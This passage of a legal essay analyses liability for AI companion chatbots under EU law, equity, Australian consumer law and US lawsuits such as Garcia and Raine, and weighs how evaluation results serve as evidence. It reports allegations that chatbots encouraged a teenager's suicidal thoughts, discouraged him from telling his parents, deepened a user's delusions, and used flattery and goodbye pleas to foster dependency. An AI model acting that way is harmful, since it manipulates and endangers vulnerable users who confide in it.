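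Users can still try suing under national law. German law, for example, allows damages for breach of a statute that protects individuals, and a lawyer could argue that Article 5 is such a statute. Consumer organisations have a clearer route, because the AI Act is on the list of laws they can enforce through collective actions.

*Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* (Bello y Villarino, 2025) argues that authorities lack the capacity to work out case by case when an AI system exploits a vulnerability, and that private lawsuits should guide them. The model is a Spanish usury law of 1908. A borrower can ask a court to annul a loan with an abnormally high and disproportionate interest rate, and a lender who loses three such cases also has to pay a fine. Applied to AI companions, this approach would let courts examine real relationships one at a time, and the regulator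 would step in when a company lost repeatedly. Its weakness is that it depends on someone suing, and a subscriber has much less reason to sue than a borrower facing ruinous interest.

An authority that does act may still struggle to meet the harm requirement. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique finds that this requirement often excludes psychological harm, and wants the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm. Recital 29 already mentions psychological health, so the wording is probably a smaller obstacle than the evidence. Dependency develops slowly, and many people who become dependent on a companion app were unhappy before they installed it, so it can be hard to prove that the app caused the harm.

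### What equity can give back

In equity, the claimant usually wants the court to undo the transaction. If the man who confided in his companion for a year had spent $20,000 on upgrades for it, he could ask for the money back. He could also rely on the inference from *Etridge*, which shifts the burden of explanation to the company and has no equivalent in the UCPD or the AI Act.

He could still lose the remedy if he waited too long, as Miss Allcard did, or kept paying after he had escaped the influence and understood what had happened. The court might also deduct something for what he received.

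If he had instead lost his friends or become depressed, undoing the purchases would not help much. English courts have occasionally awarded money when someone could not return what they had received, but the courts base the amount on the value of the transaction. A user on the free plan has no transaction to undo, even if they become seriously ill.

Australia has dealt with some of this by statute. Its consumer law forbids businesses to act unconscionably and lets victims claim damages. The consumer regulator can also ask for penalties of A$50 million or more. The ban extends to a system of conduct, "whether or not a particular individual is identified as having been disadvantaged". The regulator could therefore challenge how an app sells to people who rely on it, without finding a customer whose spending looks suspiciously large.

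### The new Product Liability Directive

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by then. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and its wording leaves it unclear whether software counts as a product. A companion app released in 2025 falls under the old rules, though a court may treat a substantially modified version as a new product. Replacing the underlying model could count as a substantial modification.

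Liability is strict under both directives, so the injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive states that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's phone or on the company's servers, and its recitals mention AI systems. The recitals also say that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its replies are likewise only information. The claimant can argue, with good reason, that the defect lies in the system that generated the replies, and that a newspaper does not adapt its column to the reader.

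The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals describe this as harm that a doctor has certified, that affects the victim's general health and that could require treatment. Depression could qualify, but ordinary loneliness or wasted time could not. The directive also covers some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses such as a subscription fee.

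A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, which resembles the average consumer standard, but it must also consider reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the intended users. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. An app marketed to lonely people must therefore be reasonably safe for them. A general assistant has no such target group, but its maker can reasonably foresee that people in distress will confide in it.

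The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the rules make this considerably easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Lawyers will probably argue about whether the AI Act's ban on manipulation is such a requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

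Causation will probably remain the hardest thing to prove. A man who became depressed while using a companion app may have lost his job around the same time, and even if the company discloses its records, they cannot show how he would have felt without the app.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have begun to consider these questions. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued Google, which had connections to the company.

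In May 2025 the judge allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to continue. She had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, so she did not decide whether the app caused the death of Garcia's son. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

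The judge's reasoning about the duty of care is especially relevant to the choice of reference person. Garcia had argued partly that the company's control over an app that targeted minors created a special relationship with her son, much as a hospital's custody of a patient does. The judge noted that Garcia cited no authority for this, but found a duty because the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. The claim could continue without a relationship of trust because vulnerable users were foreseeable.

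The case never went to trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. The companies also agreed to settle similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The ruling therefore shows which arguments a claimant may make, but not whether a jury would accept them.

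*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents, and that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users such as teenagers with mental health problems. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. It also reports the allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

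OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a companion for troubled teenagers, so the case depends on what the company could foresee from how people used it. According to JURIST, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. This is 0.15% of users, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of them, and how the model treats them would barely affect a pooled test result. But 1.2 million people is far too many for OpenAI to call such users unforeseeable today. OpenAI released the figure after Adam's death, so it does not establish what the company knew beforehand.

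A California court has coordinated *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the shared question is whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective. OpenAI could argue, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, that its chatbot is a service, not a product. A California judge gave that argument some support in 2023 by holding that social media platforms were not products. The same judge let negligence claims against the platforms continue, so winning the argument would not end the cases.

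Other cases involve adults. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT and says it drove him deeper into them. If his account is accurate, the conversation itself contained evidence of his vulnerability, as it does when a widow mentions her husband's death to a companion. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge allowed claims that OpenAI designed its AI to delude a mentally ill man into violence, and rejected the company's argument that the case was too similar to one in state court.

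Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, many of them to parents. That charge is closer to ordinary consumer law, because a court can consider how a reasonable parent would understand the claims without deciding how a vulnerable child would react to the chatbot. The states also cite the flattery and imitated emotions of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

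None of these lawsuits has yet produced a final ruling on how much user vulnerability a chatbot company must plan for. The claims that have progressed furthest rely on risks to minors and to people in a mental health crisis. A court may be less willing to find that a company should have foreseen an ordinary adult giving up an hour of sleep.

### Evaluation results as evidence

A claimant may get a company's evaluations through disclosure, and the company may offer them in its own defence. The choice of reference person affects what a result proves. In the earlier invented example of thresholds, the model raises sales of an upgrade by 20 percentage points in a vulnerable group but by only one point overall.

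If the company knew about the 20-point rise and released the model anyway, it could hardly deny that the effect was foreseeable. That knowledge would satisfy one condition of Article 5(3) of the UCPD and be strong evidence of negligence. It would be less useful for proving unconscionable conduct, because the company could know that bereaved people are susceptible without knowing that this customer is bereaved.

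The one-point overall rise would be a reasonable defence to a claim based on the average consumer, though the mean is only a rough guide to how that consumer would react. It would be almost no defence to a claim based on a vulnerable group, and it might even hurt the company, because a lawyer would ask why a company that advertises to lonely people only looked at the average.

The choice of group also affects causation. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. In the vulnerable group, 30% bought the upgrade and 10% would have bought it from the neutral chatbot, so the model accounts for at least 20 of every 30 sales, or 67%. Across all users, the rates were 11% and 10%, so the model accounts for one sale in 11, or 9%. A claimant in the vulnerable group could argue that the model probably caused the purchase, but a claimant about whom the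 court knew nothing could not.

American courts use similar reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals, where many ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk. But a group figure doesn't prove what happened to an individual. The claimant might have wanted the upgrade for months, or the chat history might show that the model never mentioned it. The percentages are most useful when the claimant's conversation fits the same pattern.

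The result must also concern the system at issue in the claim. A test of one version of a model is weak evidence about a version released six months later with a different personality, and a test with simulated users does not prove that a plea influenced a real person. A claimant would therefore want the company's records of which version was running, what instructions it had, and any comparison run on the live service.

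### Whether liability discourages testing

If a bad result can help a claimant win, companies have a reason not to look for one. In *Garcia*, for example, one claim was that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. The judge allowed it to continue partly because of alleged internal reports and research by Google employees on the dangers of the company's own models. A cautious lawyer could conclude that Google would have faced less legal risk without that research.

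Not testing is also risky. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of rushing out releases without enough safety testing. A company that does no tests gives claimants less evidence of what it knew, but it looks careless and keeps harming users it could have protected.

The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for products already in use. Suppose past users of an app have claims worth €10 million, with a 10% chance of winning if there are no internal test results and an 80% chance if there is a bad result. A bad result would then raise the company's expected cost from €1 million to €8 million. Before release there are no past users, so a bad result mainly gives the company a chance to fix the model. The incentive therefore discourages tests on live services, which are the only practical way to measure the effect of a year's use.

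Strict liability removes part of the problem, because a company is liable for a defect even if it did not know about it. The new Product Liability Directive generally excuses a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence depends on what it was possible to know, so a company cannot use it if a standard experiment that it skipped could have revealed the defect.

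JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences of strict liability, and that it could discourage companies from deploying AI systems that do more good than harm. This is a fair concern about general assistants, which benefit many people who will never appear in court. It is less convincing for a plea that keeps people online after they have said goodnight, since a company can remove the plea and keep the rest of the product.

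The law could also protect companies that fix the problems they find. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. This rule often does not cover the internal report that led to the improvement. California, where *Raine* is pending, does not apply its own version of the rule to strict liability claims.

Legislators could go further and keep evaluations confidential. A 2005 American law does this for some hospital reports on patient safety, but patients can still use their medical records. A similar rule for chatbots could protect a company's analysis of why a model failed but leave the conversation logs and raw results open to claimants. If it protected the results too, companies could hide the evidence that users most need.

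The most direct solution is to require every provider of AI companions to test its product on specified vulnerable groups and give the results to a regulator. No company could then gain by remaining ignorant. The regulator could reduce fines for companies that reported a problem and fixed it quickly, and the UCPD already directs authorities to take such repairs into account. But compulsory tests would cover only the specified groups, so companies would still need a reason to look for others.

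Courts can also make it harder for a company to benefit from not analysing its own evidence. Under the recitals of the new directive, a court can order a company to create a document by compiling evidence it already has. A company that published only an average could therefore have to break down its results by age or length of use, though it would not have to run a new experiment.

### Model developers and deployers

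Many companion apps run on a model that another company developed. The user deals with the business that offers the app, called the deployer, and usually cannot tell whether the model or the app's instructions caused a harmful message.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, the deployer would normally count as the manufacturer of the app and the developer as the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the app defective, both are liable, and the user can claim the full amount from either. The developer can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the app's design or from the deployer's instructions. The two companies can dispute who should pay or divide the cost by contract, but no contract between them can take away the user's claim.

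The judge in *Garcia* reasoned similarly, holding that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the plaintiff also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and helped integrate it into the app, and the judge found this sufficient for a claim against Google as a component manufacturer. On this reasoning, a developer that publishes a research paper takes on much less risk than one that helps a customer build a companion.

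Consumer law and equity focus more on the deployer, because it sells to the user, receives the money and wins the user's trust. A developer that deals only with businesses is harder to hold liable under these rules. The distinction matters little for general assistants such as ChatGPT, because the same company develops and deploys them.

When one company develops the model and another deploys it, a test can help separate their responsibility. Suppose the model pleads with users in 2% of goodbyes under neutral instructions and in 40% inside the app. The deployer's instructions, memory features or additional training probably account for most of the difference. If the figures were 38% and 40%, the developer would bear far more responsibility, although the deployer could have found the problem by testing a few dozen goodbyes in its own app.

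Each company should test what it controls. The developer can check whether its model tends to exploit people who seem lonely and tell deployers what it found. But the developer cannot know how an app will combine the model with a personality, a year of memories and a paid plan, so the deployer has to test the finished product on the people who use it. If a deployer markets its app to bereaved people, it cannot rely only on the developer's average score, which doesn't show how the finished app affects them.
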